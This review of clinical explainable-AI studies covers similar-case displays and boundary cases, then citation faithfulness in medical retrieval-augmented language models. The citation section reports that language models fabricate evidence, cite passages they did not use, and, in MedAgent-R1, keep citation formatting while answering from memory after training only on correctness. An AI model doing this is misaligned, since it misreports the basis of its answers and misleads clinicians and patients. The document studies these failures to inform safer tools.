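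These percentages come from few cases, and GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format. It was wrong on four cases with step-by-step reasoning and on seven with the list of five, counting only the first diagnosis listed. Some of those seven wrong diagnoses may simply have been easier to believe. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five also makes doctors less likely to consider a diagnosis that isn't on it.

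The control contained more than a bare prediction. GPT-4 wrote about 63 words on average when it gave only a diagnosis, and in the paper's example these words include the main findings on the scans. The experiment therefore compares a short text with one three times as long.

The results for radiologists and primary care physicians don't necessarily conflict. Spitzer and colleagues' GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasoning together, whereas Xu and colleagues' GPT-4V justified another model's diagnosis. The radiologists were also working in their own specialty, with 13.6 years of experience on average, so they could better judge the reasoning. Both experiments show that a display can raise accuracy without helping anyone spot a wrong prediction, which also matters for displays of similar cases.

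### What clinicians prefer and what helps them

Developers often choose explanations because clinicians like or trust them. According to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the AI more, when it gave explanations that resembled their own reasoning than when it gave only predictions. The paper interprets this as a sign that dermatologists are willing to adopt such systems.

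A later experiment tested whether explanations of this kind also make dermatologists more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). The average result is consistent with the preference, but individual results varied, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. The dermatologists used the two displays in separate phases, so practice may also have contributed to the average gain.

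In other experiments, preferences and confidence were a poor guide to accuracy. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study found the three kinds of output about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed by up to 9.7 points depending on which kind they saw. A hospital that asked them which one to buy would not have learned that the list of five was the worst choice.

The primary care physicians' confidence rose significantly with written explanations and heat maps, but not with the bare prediction, which improved their accuracy most. Their ratings of the explanations were not significantly related to their accuracy. The added confidence may have been partly justified, however, because physicians who were more confident with written explanations tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49). Without the AI, the correlation was 0.08 and not significant.

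The physicians in Solomon and colleagues' study were about equally confident with every display, whether the AI was right or wrong. Their confidence would therefore have done little to warn them when they had accepted a wrong diagnosis.

The best evidence for asking clinicians whether an explanation helps them comes from the gestational age experiment. Participants who said the prototypes had helped them tended to be those whose errors had fallen (a correlation of 0.74, p = 0.014). This result is tentative because there were only ten participants, and they gave their opinions only after using the prototypes. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about them beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit.

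This suggests that a clinician's opinion of the display is more useful after they have tried it. A hospital could let clinicians try it on patients whose diagnoses are known, tell them how they did with and without the similar cases, and let them turn it off if it doesn't help. Trying the display may also make them like it less. Participants' comfort with using such models in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale during the experiment, and their trust in the model did not rise when they saw the prototypes.

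Developers' choices are also poor evidence of what works. Heat maps are popular in dermatology, but in both of the experiments covered here that tested them, doctors gained no clear benefit from them over a bare prediction.

### The experiments side by side

The table shows how much each display changed accuracy compared with the bare prediction in the same experiment. Figures are in percentage points unless stated otherwise. The significant results are the wider gap in lay people's accuracy between right and wrong predictions when they read written explanations, and the overall gains from step-by-step reasoning and dermatologist-like explanations.

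| Experiment | Participants | Added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Similar images | +2.3 | −2.4 | +1.5 |
| | | Heat map | +0.9 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| | | Written explanation | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | Similar images | −4.8 | Little effect | −4.8 |
| | | Heat map | −3.5 | Little effect | −4.2 |
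| | | Written explanation | −10.0 | Little effect | −8.1 |
| Solomon and colleagues | 69 physicians | Labelled examples | +5 | 0 | +3 |
| | | Heat map | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Prototypes | – | – | Error 1.4 days smaller |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | Followed more often | Followed equally often | +7.2 |
| | | List of five diagnoses | Followed less often | Followed more often | −2.5 |
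| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 dermatologists | Dermatologist-like explanations | – | – | +2.8 |

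## Choosing which cases to show and when to show them

Showing similar cases added little benefit over a prediction alone in the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Solomon and colleagues. But both teams showed only cases with the predicted diagnosis, and only while the doctor was deciding. Developers could instead show cases of other possible diagnoses, pick cases near the boundary between two diagnoses, teach clinicians through cases where the AI does well, or let clinicians refine the search for similar cases.

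The evidence on these options is thin. Most of the experiments are small, several measured opinions instead of decisions, and none found a significant gain in accuracy. The best argument is probably for showing rival diagnoses, because they give the doctor something to weigh against the prediction.

### Cases for one diagnosis or for two

Suppose a classifier predicts melanoma for a dark spot, and the reference set contains these cases:

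| Stored diagnosis | Distances of the five closest cases |
| --- | --- |
| Melanoma | 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30 |
| Nevus | 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.34, 0.37 |

A label-matched lookup shows the five melanomas. The filter guarantees that they agree, so the doctor can learn only from how much they look like the patient's spot. The screen doesn't show that three nevi are closer. An unfiltered search would return those three nevi and two melanomas.

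A contrasting display shows the three closest cases for each diagnosis. Counting labels is useless here too, because every patient gets three of each, but the doctor can now see that the nevi are the closer match. Suppose the classifier calls 100 spots melanoma and is right about 80 of them. Suppose also that the nevi are closer for 8 of those 80 and for 12 of the other 20. When the nevi are closer, the chance that the prediction is right falls from 80% to 8/20, or 40%. Otherwise it rises to 72/80, or 90%.

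The doctor can also look for features that separate the two groups. If the three melanomas have ragged edges but the nevi and the patient's spot have smooth ones, the doctor has a reason to doubt the prediction. A doctor who saw only melanomas might not have thought about the edge.

The contrasting display doesn't show how common each diagnosis is among similar cases. It shows three cases of each diagnosis whether a patient's 50 closest cases include 47 nevi or are evenly split, so printing the count for each diagnosis below the images would help. The distances also depend on the reference set. If it has 900 nevi and 100 melanomas, the closest nevus will often be closer than the closest melanoma because there are more nevi. That difference in distance is reasonable evidence only if the clinic's own patients have a similar mix of diagnoses.

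Contrasting many diagnoses is also harder. Three cases for each of eight diagnoses would make 24 images, so a developer would probably show only the two or three most likely diagnoses. If the spot is a harmless age spot and the screen contrasts melanomas with nevi, both diagnoses are wrong, and the doctor may not think of a third possibility.

### Similar cases in place of an AI verdict

*Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) tested contrasting cases without any AI prediction. Sixteen orthopaedists looked for fractured vertebrae on 18 X-rays. Each doctor first gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. The software then showed the two most similar cases that agreed with this answer and the most similar one that disagreed, along with their known diagnoses. The doctor then gave a final answer.

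The doctors' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.53). They changed only 16 of their 288 answers, 11 from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. The paper's test doesn't pair each final answer with the same doctor's first answer, but doing so gives a p-value of about 0.2, which is still not significant. The team estimated that a study would need about 6,000 diagnoses to confirm such a small effect. No group took a second look without the cases, so some doctors may have corrected themselves just by looking again.

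The paper's percentages imply that all of the net gain came from the specialists:

| Doctors | Answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 spine specialists | 180 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 residents | 108 | 1 | 3 |

Yet the residents rated the cases as significantly more useful than the specialists did. The paper also suggests in one of its recommendations that less experienced readers may improve more, which contradicts these results. It estimates that the cases prevented one mistake in every six diagnoses by specialists. That can't be right, because it would mean 30 prevented mistakes, but the specialists corrected only ten.

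Average confidence rose slightly, but not significantly. When a doctor's confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. Few diagnoses changed, so most of these increases must have come with an unchanged answer. Cabitza and colleagues treat the added confidence as a benefit, but I'm less sure. Fifty answers were wrong both before and after the doctor saw the cases, and each time the doctor had just seen two cases that seemed to support the mistake.

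This happens because the doctor's first answer determines which diagnosis has the most cases on the screen. For the dark spot above, a doctor who answered "melanoma" would see two melanomas and a nevus, while a colleague who answered "nevus" would see two nevi and a melanoma. Showing equal numbers of melanomas and nevi would avoid this.

Equal numbers wouldn't prevent every misleading comparison, though. Two clinicians on the team reviewed individual X-rays and found a hard-to-see fracture whose closest matches were unfractured spines. They also found an unfractured spine whose closest match had a fracture.

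Cabitza and colleagues deliberately left out the AI's verdict. They argue that ready-made answers can make doctors dependent on the software, erode their skills, and tempt them to defer to it as protection against malpractice accusations. They expect these problems to get worse as systems become more accurate. They propose "frictional AI", which is designed to leave some of the interpretation to the user, for example by having the user answer first or by offering cases to compare. They concede that the danger still needs strong empirical confirmation, but think developers should assume it is real until shown otherwise.

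Their experiment can't settle this, because nobody received an AI verdict to depend on. Withholding the verdict may also lower accuracy. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, the prediction alone raised accuracy by about 14 points, compared with 2 points for the contrasting cases here. The tasks were different, but a hospital with a good classifier could easily lose more correct diagnoses by hiding its predictions than it would save by preventing over-reliance. It could instead show the contrasting cases first and then the prediction. Delaying the prediction might not help either, since asking for the doctor's answer first made little difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

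### Why the closest case may not be the most convincing

If a screen has room for only one case, a less similar case can be more persuasive than the closest one, as researchers in case-based reasoning noticed long ago. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) gives the example of a friend who wants to convince you that you are too drunk to drive. Ideally, the friend would point to someone just like you who drank the same amount and was over the limit. If there is no such person, someone who drank less than you and was still over the limit is a more convincing example than someone who drank more.

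Such a person lies between you and the decision boundary, where the prediction changes from "over" to "under". Doyle's thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, describes this as an a fortiori argument: if the conclusion holds for the milder case, it holds even more strongly for yours. *Explanation oriented retrieval*, by Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues, proposed choosing cases this way. Cummins and Bridge report that, in that paper's experiment, an expert preferred such a case to the closest one in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the closest case was identical to the new one.

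The original method needs an expert to specify, for each feature and each possible answer, which values would make a case persuasive. Cummins and Bridge replaced this with a search that uses the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest stored case whose diagnosis differs from the predicted one. The simplest version picks, from the cases with the predicted diagnosis, the one closest to that neighbour.

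Suppose a hospital scores sick infants from 0 to 100 for severity, and the system recommends admitting one who scores 70. The reference set contains an infant who scored 72 and was admitted, one who scored 56 and was admitted, and one who scored 48 and was sent home. The closest case is the infant who scored 72, but the system would instead find the nearest unlike neighbour, the infant who scored 48, and show the admitted infant closest to that one, who scored 56. The doctor could then reason that if a less sick infant needed a hospital bed, this one does too.

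Thirty university staff and students compared explanations from the two methods, using the drink-driving example. Twenty-seven preferred the simple version, two preferred the original, and one was undecided. But every prediction they saw was correct, so the result can't show whether these cases would help anyone notice a mistake.

In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham (2006) tested the idea in a hospital, with a system that advised whether to admit infants with bronchiolitis, a viral infection. They concluded that precedent cases with explanatory text made the system more useful to practitioners. They published a journal version with Paul Walsh, an emergency physician. According to Gates and colleagues' summary of that version, people preferred the boundary cases for bronchiolitis but not for two less complex tasks, one of them drink-driving.

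Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, reproduce one of the system's printouts. The printout recommends admitting a baby because an older baby who had responded better to treatment was admitted. It then lists points against this argument, including that the older baby had more trouble breathing before treatment. When cases are compared on a dozen features, a stored case is rarely milder in every respect, so a list like this is a good safeguard.

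A more serious problem is that the stored baby may have been admitted for reasons the system never recorded. Walsh and colleagues note that admission also depends on whether beds are free, how far away the family lives and how reliable the parents seem. If a mildly ill baby was admitted because the family lived two hours away, that admission is no evidence of how ill the next baby is. Such reasons are especially likely to matter in cases near the boundary, where small considerations can change the decision, so a method that looks for the mildest admitted babies will tend to pick ones admitted for these reasons.

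Clinicians also disagreed about which cases were useful. Walsh and colleagues had two specialists and the treating clinicians rate the system's output for 109 infants. The raters agreed moderately on whether the recommendation was right, with a kappa of 0.49 to 0.56. They agreed less on whether the stored case was useful, with a kappa of 0.36 between the treating clinicians and one specialist and about zero for the other two pairings. One expert's preference in eight of nine comparisons is therefore weak evidence of what other clinicians would want. The treating clinicians saw the output only on their next shift, so the study measured their opinions of it, not its effect on their decisions.

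### Convincing people and helping them notice errors

A boundary case with the predicted diagnosis is chosen to support the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. The nearest unlike neighbour provides evidence against the prediction, as the closest thing in the reference set to a counterexample. For the dark spot above, it is the nevus at a distance of 0.12, which is closer than any melanoma.

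People may like a display less when it also shows the closest case with the opposite outcome. Gates and colleagues had 89 people, mostly with a background in science or engineering, rate predictions of whether drinkers were over the legal limit. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation: the closest case alone, the closest case with a table of similarities, the closest case with the same comparison in text, and the closest case on each side of the limit. The display with cases on both sides had the lowest ratings. It scored about 0.3 points lower than the closest case alone on a five-point scale of how convincing it was, and about 0.25 points lower for trust.

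The counterexample, which Gates and colleagues describe as detrimental, lowered trust, and lower trust was appropriate. About half of the predictions in the experiment were wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question, and nobody told the participants which ones. None of the four displays had a negative average rating, which suggests that people trusted all of them too much.

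The ratings were related to whether a prediction was correct and seemed to be lower for wrong predictions, though Gates and colleagues don't consider this certain. They don't report whether the counterexample lowered ratings more for wrong predictions than for right ones, which a developer would need to know. If it lowered both equally, it only made participants more sceptical overall. Participants also never had to decide whether to accept a prediction.

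The bronchiolitis study found a hint that counterexamples help where it matters. Gates and colleagues summarise the results as showing that counterexamples made little difference overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong. An average over mostly correct recommendations would hide this. However, the finding reflects only people's opinions about usefulness, and these people already had doubts, so the counterexamples may have confirmed their suspicions rather than created them.

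Developers also have to decide what "unlike" means. Poché and colleagues define a counterfactual as the closest example for which the model makes a different prediction, which isn't always the closest case with a different confirmed diagnosis. If the classifier also labels the nevus at 0.12 a melanoma, a search for different predictions would skip it, even though it is a known error close to the patient. The confirmed label is more useful to someone checking a diagnosis, while the prediction is more useful to someone studying where the classifier's output changes. The screen could show both for every case.

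### Learning where the AI does well

Showing both labels also lets clinicians see how often the AI was right about similar patients. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, proposed using this for onboarding, when clinicians are getting to know a tool. Their neural network rates how well stroke survivors lift a hand to their mouth. Therapists could explore a map of a patient's nearest neighbours and see, for each one, the AI's performance and how much other therapists had agreed on the rating.

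A therapist has some reason to trust the AI on a new patient if it was right about all five neighbours, but should be careful if it was right about only two. As with QuantX, though, the neighbours come from the training data, so a good record on them is weaker evidence than a bad one.

Sixteen therapists assessed patients with two versions of the system. Both showed the AI's rating and the three most important features of the movement, but only one included the neighbours. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong about half of them. The table shows the therapists' F1 scores before and after they saw the AI's output.

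| AI's rating | Features only | Features and neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 84 → 88 | 87 → 88 |
| Wrong | 79 → 68 | 86 → 79 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the neighbours helped therapists rely on the AI more appropriately. With the neighbours, wrong AI ratings hurt the therapists' performance less, but right ratings also helped it less, so the therapists may simply have followed the AI less overall. If the AI were right 80% of the time, these changes would average out to a gain of roughly 1.0 point with features only and a loss of roughly 0.6 points with the neighbours. The therapists also did better with the neighbour version before they saw any AI output (86 against 81 overall), so the two sets of assessments differed in difficulty or in some other way.

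The overall share of right decisions rose from 88.9% to 89.6%, a difference of about one assessment out of the 128 per version. The paper's discussion gives the rise as 2.7 points, but it is 0.7. Therapists were also faster with the neighbours, taking 45 seconds per assessment instead of 60.

This study may not have tested onboarding. The protocol describes no separate training session, so the therapists may have consulted the neighbours while assessing the test patients. A better test would give one group practice with neighbours and another group the same amount of practice without them, then have both groups assess new patients using an identical screen.

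Therapists seemed to like the idea. In earlier interviews, ten of them ranked similar examples as the most useful of three kinds of explanation for getting to know the AI, and level with important features for making decisions. Using cases for training would also let a clinician spend an hour studying the AI's mistakes once instead of comparing images for every patient. But that training would go out of date whenever the developer changed the model.

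### A fixed list or a search the clinician can refine

Clinicians can refine a search only if they understand how it works. Lee and colleagues let therapists choose how many neighbours to see and which embedding to search, but the interactive parts confused some of them.

Gates and colleagues had some participants search by entering all the details of a drinker's visit at once, and others by answering questions that gradually narrowed the search. The two groups did not differ significantly in how good, convincing and trustworthy they rated the explanations. Gates and colleagues had expected the questions to help by making the search more transparent, and concluded that the case itself mattered more than how the system found it. This is only indirect evidence about clinical tools, because the participants answered set questions and couldn't reject a poor match or ask for cases that resembled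 one part of an image.

Refining a search can correct an obvious mismatch, such as scans that match the patient's body size but not the lesion. It also gives a doctor more chances to find support for a wrong diagnosis. Suppose each search has a 30% chance of returning mostly cases of a wrong diagnosis that the doctor favours. If the results are independent, a doctor who tries four searches has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting at least one such list. Real searches on one patient would overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but the doctor may well stop searching once a list supports the favoured diagnosis.

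A sensible compromise is to show every doctor the same list first, with cases for each likely diagnosis, and keep it on the screen while the doctor refines the search. The doctor can then see whether the evidence changed because the new matches are better or because conflicting cases were dropped.

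## Checking cited sources in language-model answers

Cited text seems easier to check than a similar skin photograph, because a doctor can open the source and see whether it contains the claim. This check catches some errors, but a source can contain the claim without having influenced the model's answer, and an answer can be wrong even when all its citations are accurate.

### How citations get into an answer

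Suppose a doctor asks whether a hypothetical drug A prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system retrieves passages that match the question, and its language model writes an answer such as "Drug A lowers the risk of stroke by 30%", with a link to a source.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, describe several ways to produce that link:

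- The model answers from memory, meaning from what it learned in training, and a search program then looks for sources that fit the answer.
- The model answers after reading retrieved passages, but a second, independent search supplies the citations.
- The model reads the retrieved passages and writes the citations itself.

The first two are text versions of a post-hoc lookup, so the citations don't reflect how the model reached its answer. In the third, the passages can affect the answer, as retrieved patches do in EviScreen. But the model generates the citation in the same way as the rest of its text, with no guarantee that it cites the passage that affected the answer.

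A citation can fail in four ways:

| Failure | What the doctor finds |
| --- | --- |
| The source doesn't exist | No such article |
| The source doesn't support the sentence | Drug A lowered the risk of stroke by 10%, not 30% |
| The source supports the sentence for another drug or disease | A 30% lower risk, but with drug B |
| The source supports the sentence but played no part in producing it | A 30% lower risk with drug A, just as the answer states |

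A careful reader can catch the first three. The last looks exactly like a good citation.

### Missing sources and unsupported claims

Invented sources were common when language models cited from memory. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), over 40% of the citations from Claude and Gemini and 25.5% of those from ChatGPT did not appear in PubMed, the main index of medical articles. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians that retrieves its sources, invented none. Some models still invent sources. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models for evidence on medical hypotheses. The best cited 28 real papers out of roughly 42 to 48, and one cited no real papers.

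Retrieval makes this failure easy to prevent, because a program can compare each citation with the list of documents the search returned. It is harder for a program to check whether the cited document supports the sentence.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge whether each cited passage gave enough evidence for the claim attached to it. In standard RAG systems, 12% to 18% of claims failed, including claims with no citation. The rate was 31.8% for a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. That model had learned to keep the expected format of numbered citations while filling in the claims from memory. Training for accuracy alone can apparently lead to less reliable citations.

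*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a study that found lower support rates. In medical assessments by GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the statements. The two sets of figures come from different tasks and definitions of support, so they can't show which models cite better.

### Real evidence about the wrong drug

Suppose the search for drug A returns a trial of drug B, a close relative, and the model presents B's results as evidence about A. Checks for invented facts and fake citations would miss the error, because B's results do appear in the retrieved text and the cited article is real. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026), a preprint from the medical AI company Lunit, measured how often this happens.

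Across 13 models, the error rate ranged from 8% to 87% under the conditions most likely to provoke the error. Extra medical training did not prevent it, and some models with that training reached 86.7%. In a RAG system already in use, the error affected 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs. This lower rate is a better guide to everyday use than the 87%, though it comes from only one system.

For recently approved drugs, the rate in the same system was 13.6%. Less evidence exists about new drugs, so a search presumably returns more passages about older, similar ones. Unfortunately, doctors are also more likely to need to look up a drug they haven't prescribed before.

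Better retrieval may not be enough to fix this. When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the models stopped using evidence about the wrong drug but made evidence up instead, when they evidently needed to decline to answer.

A separate check can catch the error by testing whether the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question. In Caruzzo and colleagues' test, such a check found 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of its warnings were correct. They report that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

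### Correct citations that the model didn't use

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim. They call it faithful only if the document was also among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the claim. They suspected that models often answer from memory and then look for a document containing the same words, and they call this post-rationalization.

The study tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), on general-knowledge questions with five Wikipedia passages each. The model first predicts which passages are relevant and which it will cite. It then writes a finished answer without citations before writing a version with them.

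The experiment had four steps:

1. Ask a question, such as who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. Add the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage that doesn't answer the question, such as one about a speech by Richard Nixon in 1974.
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage in the input.
4. If the answer still contains the same words, see whether the model now cites the altered passage for them.

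Wallat and colleagues altered three kinds of passage and discarded the 30% to 37% of cases in which the model's answer no longer contained the original words. In the remaining cases, the model had already given this answer without the altered passage, so a citation to that passage suggests that the model was matching words.

| Passage that received the words | Cases left | Altered passage cited |
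| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Predicted to be relevant, but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The "up to 57%" in the paper's abstract measures how often the model cited one kind of altered passage. The abstract describes it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but it doesn't show how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful. If the model cites passages 1, 2 and the Nixon speech, the third citation is clearly bad, but the answer may have come from the first two.

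Misreading could also explain the 57%, since a passage about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" looks like weak support for the answer. The 12% for random passages is a cleaner measure of word-matching, because the Nixon speech does not look like evidence about a film.

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered passages could have produced the answers by themselves. They gave the model each of the 273 altered passages in the middle row on its own. It produced the original words in 57 cases, compared with 111 when it received the passages it had originally cited. So most altered passages weren't enough to produce the answer, but often the original ones weren't either. Some of those original citations may have been unfaithful, or the model may have worded its answer differently.

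The experiment used one fairly old model and no medical questions. It shows that a model built for RAG can cite text it didn't need. The rate of such citations in a current clinical product could be much higher or lower.

### When an unused source matters

For a single decision, a doctor often doesn't need to know where the model got a claim if the cited source supports it. If a good trial shows that drug A lowers the risk of stroke by 30%, the doctor has that evidence even if the model got the claim from somewhere else.

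Whether a model used the document it cites matters especially to a hospital that relies on its documents to control the answers. If the hospital halves the recommended dose in its guideline, a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old dose and citing the guideline, which now contradicts it. Checking whether the guideline supported the answer would not have revealed the problem before the change, because the two agreed. Wallat and colleagues suggest letting a model cite its own memory as a source, so that readers can tell when a statement is not based on a document.

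A language model that relies closely on retrieved documents can repeat their errors. In *MedMeta* (2026), language models wrote the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Retrieved evidence improved every model's conclusions, but when the researchers supplied false evidence, all the models tested failed to reject it. Their citations could still have been faithful to that evidence, just as a neighbour vote can be faithful to mislabelled cases.

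A model can also describe its sources well while supporting a wrong diagnosis. In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a language model used retrieved evidence to write up diagnoses made by a separate classifier, and a second language model scored how well each text fitted that evidence. The average score was 3.60 out of 5 when the classifier was right and 3.63 when it was wrong. The classifier was wrong in only eight of the 96 cases, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to treat well-supported text as a sign of a correct diagnosis.

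### Values cited from a patient's record

Some systems cite the patient's own record instead of published articles. The cited values are already in the model's input, so researchers can hide them and rerun the model, much like the removal and swap tests for stored cases.

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes Cedar, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cedar uses 18 months of a child's records to predict outcomes at 24 months, such as high blood pressure or good control of blood sugar. It lists the values behind each prediction and the visit each value came from. For type 2 diabetes, its average area under the curve was 0.815, compared with 0.700 for conventional machine-learning models.

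Only 4 of the 70,246 values that Cedar cited did not match the record, but the test was lenient. It accepted any difference of up to 0.5, or 5% for larger values. A cited HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.8% would pass if the record had 7.2%, even though only the cited value meets the study's treatment goal of below 7%. The result is good evidence that Cedar doesn't invent measurements, but it doesn't show that every cited value was exact.

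To see whether the cited values affected the predictions, Palacios and colleagues ran three masking tests on 110 predictions:

- They hid everything except the cited values. The predicted probability changed by only about 0.05 on average, which the paper reports as a sufficiency of 0.95.
- They hid one cited value at a time. This changed the probability by 0.10 or more for only 8% of the values in type 2 diabetes and 5% in type 1.
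- They hid the ten values that Cedar had ranked as most important. This changed the probability by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.065 for ten values chosen at random.

The last test is the most convincing because it compares the cited values with others from the same records. The first test is harder to interpret because Cedar cited about 29 values per prediction in type 2 diabetes, and the main results don't show how well 29 random values would have done. The second test suggests that many of the values overlap, so hiding one changes little.

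Cedar's citations are therefore real and, as a group, influence its predictions, but they did little to help specialists find its mistakes. Two pediatric endocrinologists read Cedar's evidence and reasoning for 63 predictions, 31 of them wrong, and decided which prediction the text supported. For 29 of the 31 errors, at least one specialist reached the same wrong conclusion as Cedar, and for 24 both did.

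The two specialists disagreed with Cedar in only nine of their 62 combined judgments on wrong predictions. The agreement rates in the paper imply that they also disagreed in three of their 64 judgments on correct predictions. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but it was rare. The specialists still rated the text as useful, at 4.68 and 3.95 out of 5.

This doesn't necessarily mean that Cedar chose its evidence misleadingly. It mostly predicts that a child's condition will stay as it was at the last visit, so many of its errors come from changes that were hard to foresee. The specialists also saw only what Cedar cited. Palacios and colleagues propose a larger study in which clinicians read the full record with and without Cedar's reasoning, which would show whether the citations help or hinder them.

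### What the software around the model contributes

A model normally runs inside a harness, the software that carries out its searches and structures its report. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 750 questions about real hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to search the record, cite its evidence, and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "can't tell".

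Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. The share of claims that the cited evidence supported depended mostly on the harness:

| Harness | Models | Claims supported by the cited evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 5 from OpenAI | 96.5% |
| opencode | 6 open-weight models | 92.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 3 from Google | 89.8% |
| Claude Code | 2 from Anthropic | 87.7% |

Within Codex, accuracy ranged from 66.4% to 76.1%, while the share of supported claims stayed between 96.1% and 97.1%. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the harness largely determines whether a reader can trace an answer, and that the model determines whether the answer is correct. In a separate test, changing the harness but not the model made no clear difference to accuracy.

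The part about traceability needs some caution. Three of the four harnesses ran only their own company's models, so the table can't fully separate the harness from the company. The results for opencode are better evidence, because its six models come from several developers and still differed by only about 3 points. The judge of whether evidence supported a claim was GPT-5.5, which belongs to the family with the highest scores. (Chatrath and colleagues examine the judge's reliability separately.)

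A system can also support most of its claims and still omit required findings. GPT-5.6 Sol supported 97.1% of its claims but reported only 76.8% of the findings that the question required. Claude Opus 5 supported 88.4% of its claims and reported 84.3% of the required findings. A hospital that looked only at citation accuracy would choose GPT-5.6 Sol and get less complete reports.

The systems left out relevant medical guidelines as well as findings. The guidelines they cited were nearly always real and mostly the right ones, but depending on the system, they cited only 40.7% to 70.3% of those that applied.

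One patient with liver disease shows why omissions are hard to catch. The patient had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection, so the right answer was that the record lacked the necessary data. Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of them stated that the fluid was not infected. A doctor who opened only the cited evidence could confirm every value in it without noticing that the most important test was missing.

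### Whether clinicians notice false statements

Many clinicians now rely on cited answers. OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an account of a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Clinicians in the study submitted 270 million queries over that time, 51.9% of them about clinical decisions. They often asked about areas outside their specialty, where they are less likely to recognise a mistake without opening the source. These figures do not measure how often anyone opened a citation.

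In *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions to OpenEvidence and got 4,979 references, about 33 per answer. At one minute per reference, a doctor would need over half an hour to check one answer. They found no confirmed cases of invented references, but did not test whether the references supported the answers.

Evaluations of OpenEvidence suggest that it does well compared with other chatbots but still makes mistakes. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes two tests. In one, OpenEvidence scored 17.82 out of 25 on drug questions, the highest of five chatbots but below pharmacists' own answers. In the other, it answered 95% of questions about dosing long-acting antipsychotic injections correctly, getting only one wrong. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies,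 found no invented citations but did find errors of interpretation in answers with accurate citations. It also found that the answers often reinforced clinicians' decisions instead of changing them. This is harmless if the decision was right, but it would give a doctor who was wrong a list of references and more confidence in the decision.

Ashoo, a physician who writes about medical AI, summarises two experiments on whether clinicians notice false statements. In the first, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of its false statements, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Detection was no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

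The second, a randomized trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, involved physicians with 20 hours of AI training. Those who saw error-prone advice from a language model were 76% accurate, compared with 90% for the control group. Ashoo reports that neither the training nor access to standard medical resources made a difference. But if all the physicians had the training, the trial shows that trained physicians still follow wrong advice and doesn't show that training has no effect.

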